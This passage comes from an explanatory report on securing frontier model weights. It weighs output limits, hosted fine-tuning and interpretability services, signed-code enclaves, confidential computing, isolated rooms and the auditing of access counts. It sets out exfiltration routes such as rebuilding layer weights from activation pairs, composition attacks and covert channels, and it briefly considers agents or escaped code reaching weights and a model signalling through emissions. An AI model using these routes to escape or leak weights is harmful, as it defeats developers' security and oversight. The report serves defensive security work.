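| The token itself | About 2 bytes | About 480 billion |
| The probability of one chosen token | 4 bytes | 250 billion |
| One internal vector | 33 KB | About 30 million |

The bound limits how much could leak, but it doesn't show that anyone could rebuild the model from 30 million vectors. That would require every vector to consist entirely of new information about the weights, and real vectors mostly reflect the input text. So if researchers have received far less data than the model's effective size, the developer can be confident that they don't have a copy. If they have received more, the developer has to rely on the weights being hard to work out, and a new technique could make that easier.

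The minimum also shrinks with the effective size. If a useful copy could be 100 times smaller than the stored model, the minimum falls to about 300,000 vectors, fewer than the million in the modest research sample. Even in 2021, Elhage and colleagues found it "not uncommon to manipulate tens of gigabytes of data in an experiment". A researcher who trains an analysis tool on 500 million vectors from the example model would need 16 TB of data, or 16 times the size of the model. If she needed all this on her own machine, the bound would not protect the developer.

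A small choice in an interface, such as whether it returns only tokens or full scores, can greatly change how long extraction takes. RAND mentions output tokens and scores together, as if a service could return either. But a full set of scores for 100,000 possible tokens carries roughly as much information as an internal vector, because the model calculates all the scores from one such vector. RAND says that a limit of 100 tokens a second for each account would probably make extraction take months. At that speed, the bound gives a minimum of 150 years for the example model if the service returns only tokens, and three and a half days if it returns the full scores.

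The bound also offers little assurance about RAND's pair of fine-tuning services. Suppose each training step uses a million tokens, and each service returns one vector per token. The researcher then receives 66 GB per step, so after 16 steps she has received more data than the model contains. The security team could still certify the services, but only by judging that nobody knows how to recover the weights from those vectors.

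RAND is more cautious at SL5, where one of its options is a sealed device that holds the weights and supports only inference and fine-tuning. The hardware would restrict the loss function and other settings so that nobody could extract the weights with the number of requests expected over the device's lifetime. RAND also asks for a constant response time at SL5, because delays that vary with the calculation reveal information about it.

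### Training services such as Tinker

Thinking Machines, an AI company, released a fine-tuning service called Tinker in October 2025. According to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025), Tinker handles scheduling, accelerators and checkpoints, while users control the training through simple Python calls. It is therefore good evidence of what researchers can do without handling the weights. But the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so Thinking Machines has not had to keep the weights secret.

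The researcher writes a training loop that runs on an ordinary computer with no accelerator. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* lists the main operations. One runs her examples through the model, calculates the gradients and stores them on the server. A second updates the model with the stored gradients, and a third generates text from the updated model. She can also save her progress, which, according to Thinking Machines' reference page *TrainingClient*, returns a path that names a location on the server and is enough to resume training later.

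Older fine-tuning services usually made customers use the company's own training method. Tinker's users can write their own loss functions, but these functions receive only log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the chosen tokens. This makes them different from what RAND warned about, though the two sound similar. According to Thinking Machines, Tinker splits the gradient calculation in two and does not send the researcher's function to the server.

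The split relies on the chain rule from calculus. If ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on are the log probabilities, the gradient of the loss L for any weight w is

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂ℓ₁)(∂ℓ₁/∂w) + (∂L/∂ℓ₂)(∂ℓ₂/∂w) + …

The researcher's computer can calculate the first factor in each pair because it depends on her formula but not directly on the weights, and the server can calculate the second because it depends on the weights but not on her formula.

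Suppose she wants the model to assign two tokens equal probability and sets L = (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)². The server runs the model and returns ℓ₁ = −1 and ℓ₂ = −3. Her computer calculates a loss of 4, with derivatives of 4 with respect to ℓ₁ and −4 with respect to ℓ₂. It sends the two derivatives back to the server, which uses them to calculate the gradient for every weight it is training. She can do this without seeing the weights or sending the server her formula, but the model has to run forward twice and the data has to cross the network an extra time.

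Fireworks AI, which sells a similar service, uses the same division of labour. In this design the researcher's computer needs only one log probability per token. For a step of a million tokens that is 4 MB, over 16,000 times less than the 66 GB from RAND's pair of services. This design is better for a secret model, and it still supports most common training methods.

Tinker has no operation for reading a named weight of the original model or the vectors inside the model. It also trains only a small add-on, of the type described earlier, and leaves the original weights fixed, partly for efficiency, since many customers can then share one loaded copy of the model. Such services can also offer training of all the parameters, as Fireworks AI does.

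A developer could not simply copy Tinker for its secret models, however, because Tinker lets customers download the add-ons they have trained. If an add-on has 0.2 percent as many weights as the example model, each download is 2 GB, and it counts towards the total output because its numbers depend on the original weights. Researchers inside a company rarely need to download the add-on, so the developer could leave that operation out. The developer would also have to check exactly what each remaining operation returns. According to Thinking Machines' reference, for example, the main training operation's result includes "gradients", and a full set of gradients for the add-on would be far larger than a list of log probabilities.

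### How much fine-tuning could move?

Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control and security* argues that frontier developers should build services like Tinker for their own staff. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, makes an "informed guess" that 90 percent of the researchers who fine-tune models at those companies run their scripts on machines that can access the weights. If that is right, a large share of the people with effective access to the weights have it because they fine-tune models, and most of them could lose it without changing what they study.

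Redwood Research adds that a service can hide the model's architecture along with its weights. It can also record everything the model writes, whereas a researcher who runs the model with her own code can avoid logging its output. The service's restrictions also apply to an AI agent working under a researcher's account. The researcher could still try to train a model to behave badly in ways the service's monitors don't notice, and Redwood Research says it is unclear whether anyone can prevent or detect this. She could also try to break into the servers, though the organisation thinks they would be far easier to defend than weights that researchers handle directly.

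Redwood Research doesn't know whether interfaces that hide the weights would slow research overall. Every step has to cross the network, which matters more for small experiments than for large ones. If the crossings add 0.2 seconds, a 10-second step takes 2 percent longer, but a half-second step takes 40 percent longer. On the other hand, researchers who share a loaded model don't each need 16 accelerators of their own.

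It had early access to Tinker in return for bug reports and a mention in the launch announcement. This is a reason for some caution about its enthusiasm, although it also means it had used the product. Its strongest evidence about researchers' preferences comes from inference, where it reports that they were "thrilled" to use a central server instead of running models themselves. Its claim that they would feel the same about training is a prediction.

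### Interpretability at a distance

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a research service, funded by the US National Science Foundation, that runs large open-weight models for scientists who want to study their internals. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *NNsight and NDIF*. The researcher writes her experiment in ordinary PyTorch style, using a library called NNsight. Before anything runs, the library turns her code into a graph, which is a list of operations and the points in the model where each one reads or replaces a value. It sends the graph to the server, which carries out the operations as the model runs. The server returns only the values she marked for saving.

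In one experiment, a researcher sets three neurons in one layer of a small Llama model to a high value. The model then completes "The truth is the" with the opposite of what it would otherwise have written, such as "lie" instead of "truth". The researcher sends three numbers that identify the neurons and gets back the model's output, so she doesn't need to read any weights.

The graph can use all 217 of PyTorch's basic operations on arrays, so researchers can do most of what they would do on their own machines, including calculating gradients and training small tools. The graph is still more restrictive than Anthropic's Garcon, which accepted any Python code. A server can check a list of known operations before it runs them, and arithmetic on arrays cannot open files or make network connections. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider Garcon's approach unsafe when several users share a model,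 and they designed NDIF for sharing.

Their tests suggest that working remotely doesn't have to be slow. They compared NDIF with running the same experiment on a cluster, using models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters. NDIF added a roughly constant communication delay but saved the time needed to load the model, so it was faster for models of 3 billion parameters or more. It was also much faster than Petals, which has to send the model's internal vectors back and forth because the user's own computer edits them. Running the analysis where the model is hosted is both faster and safer, since less data leaves the server.

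But NDIF does not hide the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that users cannot access the parameters directly and "interact with a copy". Using a copy protects other users' experiments, which would go wrong if somebody altered the shared model, but anyone who can read the copy can read the weights. The project page for *NNsight and NDIF* lists access to model parameters as a feature. This is harmless for open models because NDIF's users must already have permission to download them.

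Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could adopt their system for secret models and keep the parameters secure. Companies would have to remove the operations that read parameters, but the toy example shows why that would not be enough. NNsight gives access to the inputs and outputs of every part of a model. Only the layer's own computation separates the vector that enters a linear layer from the one that leaves it, so a researcher who can read enough of these pairs can work out the layer's weights. For one of the example model's square arrays, 16,384 pairs would be enough, or about 1 GB of output. With this sort of interface, the amount of data a thief needs could be fairly close to the theoretical minimum.

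A developer could make this harder by letting researchers read vectors only at a few points, such as between whole layers, so that each pair spans several nonlinear steps. It could also return only summaries, such as the ten texts that most strongly activate a neuron. Some research would still work well under these limits. Elhage and colleagues built a simpler and less powerful version of their tool for analysing the internal values of one text at a time, and found it sufficient for many experiments. But "many" is not a precise count, and the simpler version still returned internal values.

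### Which research fits which interface

| Work | Suitable interface | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Most evaluations | Text in, text out | Good |
| New tasks and graders for reinforcement learning | Hosted training | Good |
| Fine-tuning with a new loss function | Hosted training that returns log probabilities | Good, with slower steps |
| Testing what a model does once it no longer refuses | Hosted training, with records of every request | Good |
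| Making the model faster | Small models or early checkpoints, then a fixed test on the real one | Possible with delay |
| Interpretability with an established method | Reads and edits at approved points, with summaries returned | Possible with delay |
| Interpretability that needs new measurements or the weights themselves | None known | Poor |
| Repairing a full training run | None known | Poor |

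Redwood Research divides the work similarly. It thinks that most machine learning research at frontier companies, perhaps the vast majority, could continue without direct access to dangerous weights. It suggests counting weights as dangerous if their model is more capable than any available at the time. Some researchers could use interfaces like Tinker, and others could work on small models or very early checkpoints, including many who study pre-training, new optimisers or speed. Redwood names interpretability as the main exception.

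No company has published figures that would test this estimate. If it is roughly right, it would ease the dispute over RAND's limits. Suppose 500 people at a developer launch jobs on its best model, and a tenth of them cannot use a restricted interface. Those 50 would fit within RAND's limit of 100 for people who run arbitrary code under an output limit, and would exactly meet its limit of 50 for an isolated network. Redwood Research argues that security would improve a lot even if 10 percent of researchers still needed direct access, because the security team could concentrate on them.

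The developer would also have to count the engineers who maintain the service as having access to the weights, because the service's code loads the weights and any code they write for it could do the same. There may be few of these engineers, but a mistake or malicious change by one of them could expose the model to everyone who uses the service. For this reason, RAND wants any code that accesses the weights to offer only simple forms of access.

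Interpretability researchers could do some of their work on weaker models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, about 61 percent studied models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. So researchers can develop methods without a frontier model, though they may have used weaker models because large ones cost too much to run. But a safety team that wants to know whether its company's newest model is deceptive has to examine that model.

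### Can the interface grow with the research?

A fixed list of operations seems poorly suited to research, since nobody knows in advance what a researcher will want to measure. Supporters of restricted interfaces can reply that the list can grow. When an experiment needs a new operation, the researcher can propose it, and the security team can review it and add it for everyone. Thinking Machines already does something similar by inviting users to suggest custom loss functions for its built-in list.

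Adding new operations to the interface works for methods that many people will use for months, but it works badly for an interpretability researcher who changes her code several times an hour. At SL4, RAND wants at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of any change to a weight interface's code, so that several people have a chance to see it and block it. If ten measurements each depend on the previous result and each needs a new operation, the waiting alone takes at least ten days.

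Each operation added to the interface can also create a new way for weights to leak, sometimes by combining with an operation that was safe before. An operation that returns the vector entering a linear layer and one that returns the vector leaving it may each be safe alone, but together they expose the layer's weights. Reviewers must consider 45 pairs with 10 operations and 190 with 20, before counting combinations of three or more. They will also be under pressure to approve new operations, because the researcher can describe the experiment she needs to run, while the leak is only a possibility.

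Tinker may show how an interface can gain features for good reasons. The current reference from Thinking Machines describes custom losses that run on the server, which saves a trip over the network, in addition to losses that run on the researcher's own computer. The server-side losses still receive only log probabilities. But if the server runs a researcher's code in the same process as the weights, that code may be able to reach the weights by other means, so the two are no longer strictly separated. A developer that added this feature for a secret model would have to isolate the code from the weights and show that the isolation works.

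The objection is strongest against operations that return vectors. An operation that returns one score per experiment adds little to the total output, even if the reviewers have misjudged it, because a researcher would have to run it billions of times to collect the equivalent of a small model. A developer could therefore approve single-score operations fairly freely and be much stricter about the rest.

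A developer could also give each researcher a single output quota covering all operations. At SL3, RAND requires only one type of protection for each way of reaching the weights, so a developer that certifies its operations need not also limit their output. At SL4 it has to limit output anyway, because the hardware cap applies to every connection out of the protected machines. A quota on top of certified operations would guard against combinations that reviewers miss, because a researcher cannot learn more from 20 operations together than the total amount they return to her. The quota would hardly affect people who fine-tune or evaluate models, since they receive mostly text and single numbers. Interpretability researchers would reach it first, and the approved operations are also least likely to be enough for them.

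## Do approved code, protected hardware and isolated rooms solve the problem?

Some researchers have to compute on the weights themselves, and neither an output limit nor a fixed set of operations suits them all. A developer can let them do this while restricting either the code they run or their means of getting data out. If the developer runs only approved code, a researcher may no longer be able to read the weights, but she has to wait for a review whenever she changes her program. In an isolated room, she can change her program freely and read every weight, but she will find it hard to leave with a copy. Protected hardware guards the weights against the people who operate the machines, so it restricts the researcher only if the developer combines it with approved code.

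### The confinement problem

The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the general difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data needs to be sure that the program can't pass the data on. Lampson called preventing such leaks "confining" the program.

Lampson listed several ways a program could leak the data it is given. It might save the data somewhere its author can read later, or hide it in something it legitimately sends, such as the bill for its services. It might also use what Lampson called a covert channel, an effect nobody intended for communication. For example, a program that alternates between heavy computation and idling changes the speed of the whole computer, and another program can time those changes and read them as ones and zeros.

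Here the weights are the confidential data and the researcher's code is the untrusted program. This is harder than Lampson's problem in one way, because the results go to the researcher who wrote the program rather than to the developer who owns the weights. Lampson's customer owned the data and received the results, so the program could safely return anything to him. Even if the developer blocked every other way for the weights to leak, the researcher could put them in her results. The developer therefore has to restrict what the program can compute or what the researcher can do with its output.

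### Running only approved code

Thiergart and colleagues restrict the program in their draft SL5 standard. An organisation keeps its protected models in weight enclaves, which are isolated parts of the network that contain every system with direct access to the weights. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware caps how much data can leave it. The enclaves sit inside a larger SL5 network, which also has no connection to the outside world.

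Machines in an enclave run only programs on an approved list. The organisation tests each program and then signs it, which means using a secret key to calculate a number from the file. If anyone later changes a single character, the number no longer matches. The accelerators themselves check the signatures, both on the main program and on the small programs for individual calculations. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding, in which a researcher types a command, sees the result and types another, because each command would be new, untested code.

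The signature protects the weights only if the signed program doesn't accept further code as input. A tool like Anthropic's Garcon could have a valid signature and still run any Python function a researcher sent it. Reviewers therefore have to check what a program lets its users do, as well as what it does when its author runs it.

Suppose an interpretability researcher suspects that the model can detect when somebody is testing it. She thinks a certain pattern in its internal vectors grows stronger when a prompt looks like a test, and she wants to measure the pattern on 10,000 prompts.

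She begins outside the enclave, where Thiergart and colleagues allow less dangerous models and code that has not passed a full review. She can write her program there and try it on a smaller model as freely as she does now. When it works, she submits it for testing and signing. The draft sets no time limit for this step. At SL3, RAND already asks security staff to review sensitive actions in advance, and it accepts that the delay may be significant. Suppose testing and signing take one working day.

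The program then runs on the real model for ten minutes and returns 10,000 scores. At 4 bytes each, they total 40 KB, small enough to leave the enclave easily. The scores show that the pattern also grows stronger on ordinary school exams, so it may be unrelated to the model noticing a test. If she wrote the program to accept any list of prompts, she can send it a better list and have new scores ten minutes later. To find out which part of the previous layer produces the pattern, she needs new code and another day's review.

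If the project takes 20 measurements and five of them need new code, she spends a little over three hours running programs and five working days waiting for reviews. Mistakes add to the delay. Her program may work on a small model that fits on one accelerator but fail on a large one split across 16. She can't open a session in the enclave to find out why, so she has to guess at the fault, correct it and submit the program again.

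She can avoid some reviews by writing programs with more settings, but the settings can become so flexible that they amount to a programming language. A program that applies any sequence of calculations to any part of the model needs only one signature, yet it gives her nearly all the freedom that requiring signatures was meant to remove. Reviewers, like the designers of a restricted interface, must decide how much one approval should cover.

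Reviewers would also have to approve a great deal of existing code before the researcher could start, because signing her 50 lines does little good if they call a million-line library that nobody has examined. At SL4, RAND wants a thorough security review of every application on a device with access to the weights, and thinks that popular machine learning platforms would probably fail because they depend on so much other software. A developer would have to spend a lot of effort securing such a platform or build its own.

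If the reviews work, the people who can approve and sign code have effective access to the weights, at least when they act together, and a researcher who can only submit code no longer does. Thiergart and colleagues suggest requiring two people for sensitive operations on protected models, including at least one custodian of the weights when the operation involves the weights. A count of the people with access to an enclave should therefore include the reviewers, even if none of them runs experiments.

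### Experiments that AI models run

Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5 to matter most at a company whose models carry out much of its AI research. Such models could write far more experiments than people could review, so the draft keeps the experiments away from the weights. The protected model runs inside an enclave, where it can design an experiment and write the code, but the code runs elsewhere in the SL5 network, on confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges.

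So an AI agent can try a new training method on a small model without waiting for anyone. This arrangement also stops agents that work under a researcher's account from inheriting her access to the weights. But an experiment on the protected model's own weights has to run inside the enclave, so its code must be tested and signed, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Interpretability work on the strongest model would therefore gain much less from automation than research that can use small models.

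The confined machines must also keep code from escaping. Escaped code would still be outside the enclave, but it would be on a network where people develop the programs they later submit for signing, and it might alter one of those programs before the reviewers saw it. This is one reason for reviewers to check the finished file even if they trust its author.

### What confidential computing protects

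Confidential computing protects the weights while a machine is using them, which ordinary encryption does not do. The processor's hardware isolates an area, called a trusted execution environment, from the rest of the machine. Programs inside it can work with the data, but the operating system and administrators can read only an encrypted version.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on a server with eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. Intel's processor keeps the whole job in encrypted memory, with keys that the host system never has. Nvidia's hardware encrypts the traffic between the processor and the accelerators, and between accelerators. Before anyone sends in the weights, the hardware can produce a signed record of the software it loaded at startup. This is called attestation, and it lets the owner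 of the weights check what is running before handing over the key.

Nvidia's confidential accelerators, like the encrypted ones that OpenAI proposed, don't stop the researcher from reading the weights, because her job runs inside the protected area. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of the technology's speed and cost, reports that users can run their programs on these accelerators unchanged. That includes programs that read the weights.

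Confidential computing does shorten the list of people with access. Administrators who maintain a cluster can often read its machines' memory, even if they never run a model. If a developer rents its machines, some of the cloud company's staff may be able to do the same. Confidential computing is meant to shut out both groups. A developer that adopted it could truthfully report that fewer people had access, even though every researcher who launched jobs had the same access as before.

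At SL4, RAND avoids this gap by requiring more than the hardware. The protected area must create the key to the weights and never release it. It must run only audited and signed code chosen in advance, which may decrypt the weights, run the model and return the model's response, but do nothing else. RAND also wants protection against physical attacks. The rule about code removes the researcher's access, and the hardware enforces that rule by withholding the key from any other code.

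These conditions suit a chat service, but they rule out most interpretability research, which needs a model's internal vectors and not only its responses. RAND's text describes inference and does not say how a researcher would study a model's internals under the same conditions. A developer could audit and sign an interpretability program, but the research would then face the same delays as in the weight enclave.

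### The state of the hardware in 2026

In 2024, RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, but thought the version for accelerators was not ready for everyday use. The hardware has improved a lot since then. According to *Confidential LLM Inference*, Nvidia's H100, the main accelerator at the time, did not protect its own memory or its direct links to other accelerators. Its successor, Blackwell, encrypts both.

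Protected hardware is also fast enough to use. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same server with the protection on and off, and found that protection slowed well-configured inference by about 1 to 3 percent. With unsuitable settings, the slowdown rose to 30 to 40 percent, so a careless test could easily make the technology look impractical. Training on eight accelerators slowed by 10 to 13 percent, nearly all of it from encrypting the traffic between them. That would add roughly ten days to a 90-day training run. However, a frontier run uses thousands of servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers.

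The researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, so an independent test is desirable. They say that Nvidia reports similarly low figures for inference, but Nvidia sells the chips. They were careful to change only the protection between runs, and they report the bad results along with the good. They measured only the protection's effect on performance and did not test whether it would stop an attacker.

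Performance engineers would lose some of the measurements they use every day. Nvidia turns off detailed profiling of programs on a protected accelerator and restricts precise timers, because both could leak information about the data. Such a leak is a modern case of Lampson's covert channel. An engineer who wants to know why a calculation is slow would have to test it on an unprotected machine, perhaps with random numbers in place of the weights.

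Thiergart and colleagues name several security gaps in the accelerators on sale when they wrote in March 2026. Blackwell relies on the protected area of the server's main processor to isolate its memory and verify its code, so an attacker who defeats the processor may defeat the accelerator too. They want accelerators that can shut out the rest of the server without relying on the processor. They also note that manufacturers do not claim their hardware can withstand physical attacks, so it still does not meet one of the conditions RAND set in 2024.

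Outsiders cannot easily judge how serious the remaining weaknesses are. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to piece together how Nvidia's system works because it is proprietary, very complex and hard to inspect. They tested whether data stayed protected while moving between the processor and the accelerator, and reported their security findings to Nvidia. A developer that uses this hardware relies largely on Nvidia's own assurance.

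Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) reported in March that the chips for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin platform were in full production and that Nvidia intended to ship the platform in the second half of the year. Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features take years to develop and that buyers have to ask for them while a chip is still being designed, so a gap in today's designs could last until the end of the decade.

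### Approved operations that leak when combined

Thiergart and colleagues describe another gap, which would remain even if the hardware worked perfectly. In what they call a composition attack, someone combines signed operations to leak the weights, as can also be done with the operations of a restricted interface. They say current accelerators have nothing to prevent this.

A small example shows why it is hard to rule out. Every language model has to multiply arrays of numbers, so an enclave must approve multiplication. It must also approve an operation that sends out a result, or nobody could use the model. But multiplying an array by the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, leaves the array unchanged:

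W × I = W

If W is an array of weights, the multiplication returns those weights and the second operation sends them out. Both operations carry valid signatures, but running one straight after the other leaks the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues discuss two remedies. The accelerator could check the order of operations and refuse any unapproved sequence. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does this in the accelerator's built-in software and doesn't need to trust the server's main processor. Or the developer could fuse many small steps into one large program and verify it as a whole, so that nobody can interrupt it or take out a partial result. This doesn't need the chip maker's help, but it makes the developer's software more complicated.

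Both remedies suit a service that performs the same calculation billions of times. Interpretability researchers want to run new sequences of operations, and they often want the partial results that fusing would hide. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such checks are feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning or interpretability. Until someone answers it, a developer can't assume that signing each operation will keep a researcher from the weights.

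### Isolated rooms

Under RAND's most flexible option at SL3, researchers can run any program, read any weight and look at as much output as they like, but they must work on a computer or network with no outside connection, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. RAND calls this promising for the most flexible needs, and it is the only one of its options that would let an interpretability researcher work almost as she does now.

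The option assumes that a person without a device can take out very little data. Someone who copies one character a second by hand for eight hours a day, with each character holding half a byte, takes out about 14 KB a day. At that rate, copying a version of the model compressed to 10 GB, the most pessimistic size considered earlier, would take about 1,900 years. Memorizing it would be no faster. The assumption is safe for weights copied with pen and paper, but a training method or an encryption key would fit on one sheet.

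An isolated room fails as soon as someone gets a storage device past the door. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold all 1 TB of the example model, so one failed search could be enough to lose all the weights. With an output limit, by contrast, a mistake by the people guarding the network shortens the developer's safety margin by days or weeks. RAND warns that it may become harder to make sure that people are carrying no digital technology, and ordinary-looking glasses can already contain a camera.

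Covert channels are a smaller worry for weights, since a channel running at 1,000 bits a second would need two and a half years to carry 10 GB. RAND's list of attacks cites experiments in which computers with no network connection sent data through an internal speaker or by using their memory chips as a radio transmitter. Thiergart and colleagues consider that an advanced AI model might signal through its hardware's electromagnetic emissions, which is one reason they want shielded racks.

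RAND says that isolated rooms cost more than its other options and are harder to expand, but gives no figures. The building and its guards cost money, and work takes researchers longer because they have to travel to the room and can't look up an error message or download a missing package once inside. In the SL5 draft, outside data also stays in a separate area until it passes screening for hidden attacks, so even a public set of test questions might arrive late.

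Staffing could cost even more. Thiergart and colleagues would put every machine and desk with access to the SL5 network in a secure area, where two authorised people must be present at all times. Only people with the highest of the draft's five clearance levels could enter without an escort, although that level is meant for custodians of the weights. Read literally, these rules would require a company either to give all its ordinary researchers the custodians' clearance or to have a custodian escort them all day.

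Results still have to leave the room, and at SL5 RAND adds rules for this. Transfers should be rare, and several people must approve each one. The storage device may hold at most 1% of the size of the weights, and at most 50 GB may leave each month. The monthly limit is surprisingly high for the 1 TB model. It allows 600 GB a year, twelve times what RAND's SL4 cap would allow, and a copy compressed to 100 GB could leave in two months. A 10 GB copy would fit on a single permitted device. For a model of this size, protection depends mainly on the people who approve the transfers. They would have to tell genuine results from a disguised copy of the weights.

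### How statistical offices check results

Statistical offices have long experience of such checks. They have promised to keep their tax records, medical histories and census forms confidential, but economists and health researchers can do valuable work with these records. Since the 1990s, the US Census Bureau has let approved researchers analyse such data in secure research centres. The researchers write their own programs and see detailed records, but they can't take anything out until Bureau staff have checked it. Other countries run similar centres, some of which now let researchers connect remotely to a protected system.

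The checkers look for results that reveal something about one person or business. They may refuse a table if one of its cells describes only a few people, or if a single company accounts for most of a total. Approval typically takes days, and sometimes weeks. This is tolerable because researchers wait only when they want to take results out, and they can keep running analyses inside in the meantime. A researcher who depends on signed code, however, has to wait before she can try each new idea.

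Checkers can be too cautious and block harmless results, or hurry and let through a table that reveals too much. The hardest errors to catch involve several results that are safe separately but not together. Suppose one table gives the average salary of a firm's 50 employees as $60,000, and another gives the average for the 49 who are not directors as $55,000. Each average covers many people, but the salaries add up to $3,000,000 in the first case and $2,695,000 in the second, so the only director earns $305,000.

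This is the statistical version of a composition attack, and it has worked on a large scale. The Census Bureau found that it could reconstruct many individual records by combining the tables it had published from its 2010 census. Partly for this reason, it deliberately added random errors to its 2020 tables. The Bureau had applied its own protections to the 2010 tables, so even an experienced office can approve results one by one and miss what they reveal together.

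A developer that copied this system would find small results easier to handle. Leaking one person's salary is already serious, but even a thousand weights are useless to a thief. A table of 200 numbers takes up about 800 bytes, so a thief would need more than 12 million such tables to assemble a 10 GB copy of the weights. The developer could therefore release small tables and charts automatically, count their total size, and have its checkers spend their time on larger files. This would remove most of the delay that economists put up with.

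Large files are much harder for a developer to check than for a statistical office. A checker can read a table of salaries and understand it, but nobody can tell by looking at 10 GB of internal vectors whether someone has hidden weights among them, especially if the weights were first encrypted to look like random noise. The checker could rerun the researcher's program and compare the output, but would still have to work out whether the program was written to hide weights. The safer rule is to refuse large files and have researchers finish their analysis inside the room, as economists already do.

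## How could an outside reviewer check a claimed access count?

Suppose a developer with 1,000 employees announces that only 15 people can access the weights of its best model. To check this, an outside reviewer has to find out who can cause code to run on the machines where the model is loaded. The weight file's permission list isn't enough, even if it has exactly 15 names on it, because it shows only who can open the file. Other people may be able to read the weights by running code on those machines.

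### Counting from the code

The reviewer begins by listing every system that loads the model, including the training and research clusters, the evaluation machines, the servers that handle customer requests and any machines at partner companies. The list should also include systems that load late checkpoints or fine-tuned versions.

The developer's inventory may be incomplete. At SL2, RAND accepts that a company may have untracked copies of the weights, for instance because researchers copied them to another server to use them. The reviewer can check the inventory against records the developer keeps for other purposes. The scheduler normally records which jobs ran on which machines, and the key management system normally records which accounts asked for the key that decrypts the weights. If a machine appears in those records but not in the inventory, the developer has to explain why. Neither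 record would reveal a copy that somebody had decrypted and saved elsewhere, so the reviewer also needs a search of the developer's storage.

For each system, the reviewer then lists the people who can submit code or alter the code that runs there. They include people who launch jobs, edit shared libraries or administer the machines, as well as people who can grant themselves one of these rights. Experts told RAND that certain people in operations or legal departments may have emergency "break glass" access, which can extend to all the relevant encryption keys. These people may never launch a job, in which case the reviewer would not find them in the scheduler's records.

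The date of the list matters if access is temporary. For example, 20 people might have access at any given moment, but 200 might have it at some point in a three-month period. The reviewer should ask for both numbers, and for the number of people who could get access by requesting it.

Next, she classifies each route by what it lets a user take out. A person who can run arbitrary code with no output limit can read the weights and may be able to send them out. With an output limit, that person can still read the weights but can only take them out slowly. Someone who can only start a fixed test and see its score can do neither. A restricted interface belongs in the same class as the fixed test only if a user can't rebuild the weights from everything it returns.

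Finally, the reviewer removes duplicates, because one person may appear on several lists or have several accounts. Accounts that AI agents use need a separate line.

### From 15 people to 475

In this invented company, 409 people can launch jobs that run their own code on the model. Nine of them are among the 15 who can read the storage, so this list adds 400 people. Another list names 230 people who can change libraries that those jobs import. The reviewer has already counted 170 of them, so that list adds 60. The three lists contain 654 entries but only 475 different people. That is more than 30 times as many people as the developer claimed.

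The difference would greatly change an estimate of risk. Under the earlier calculation, if each person has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak is about 1.5 percent with 15 people and 38 percent with 475. If a good output limit were in place, the 38 percent estimate would be much too high.

The developer now moves 300 of the job users to a sound, restricted interface and removes their right to launch jobs on the model. This should leave 175 people with effective access.

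| What a person can do | Developer's claim | Reviewer's count | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the stored weights | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Run their own code on the loaded model | Not counted | 400 | 100 |
| Change libraries that those jobs import | Not counted | 60 | 60 |
| **Total with effective access** | **15** | **475** | **175** |
| Use only the restricted interface | Not counted | 0 | 300 |

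Removing duplicates can cause a mistake. The table lists each person once, but many of the job users can also edit the libraries. If 120 of the 300 keep that permission after the move, they can still get their code into other people's jobs, and the true total is 295. The reviewer therefore has to record every route each person has and remove duplicates again whenever the developer closes a route.

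The total of 175 is also correct only if it already includes the engineers who maintain the new interface. The 60 library editors all belong in that total only if they can make changes without a second person's approval. If they can't, the developer should report them separately.

An outsider can learn much more from a count for each class of access than from the total. Two developers could both report 175 people, but one where all 175 can copy the stored file is much less well protected than one where five can copy it and 170 run code under a strict output limit. The outsider can also compare the count for each class with RAND's limits for SL3. At the invented company, 15 people can read the storage, which is within RAND's limit of 20 for making copies. After the move, though, 109 people, including nine of those 15, can still launch jobs with their own code. That is slightly over RAND's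 limit of 100 for arbitrary code, even if the company limits their output. RAND has no separate allowance for library editors.

A developer that adopted Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard would already have some of the information in its sensitivity levels, which the draft requires it to review every year. The reviewer could look for people who have a low level but run jobs on the model.

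### Testing whether an account can read the weights

All these lists come from the developer, so the reviewer needs some evidence that doesn't depend on them. One good test uses a worthless model, so the real weights are never at risk. The developer fills a model of the usual format with random numbers, hides a marker among them, and stores and loads it under exactly the same rules as the real one. Someone with an ordinary research account then tries to report the marker. If she can't open the file but a job she launches can read the marker, then people missing from the permission list can have effective access.

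The reviewer should choose the test accounts herself. The invented developer claims that 985 of its employees have no access, but 400 of those 985 can launch jobs on the model. If she tests ten of the 985 at random, the chance that she picks none of the 400 is about 0.5 percent, so a morning of testing would almost certainly expose the error.

A small omission is much harder to find this way. If the developer had left out only five people, a random sample of ten would miss them all about 95 percent of the time. The test would also miss the 60 library editors if each employee only tried to launch a job, because an editor reaches the model by changing a library and waiting for someone else's job to import it. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, since a more skilled person might have succeeded. The test can mislead if the developer protects the worthless model more strictly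 than the real one, so the reviewer should compare the permissions on both.

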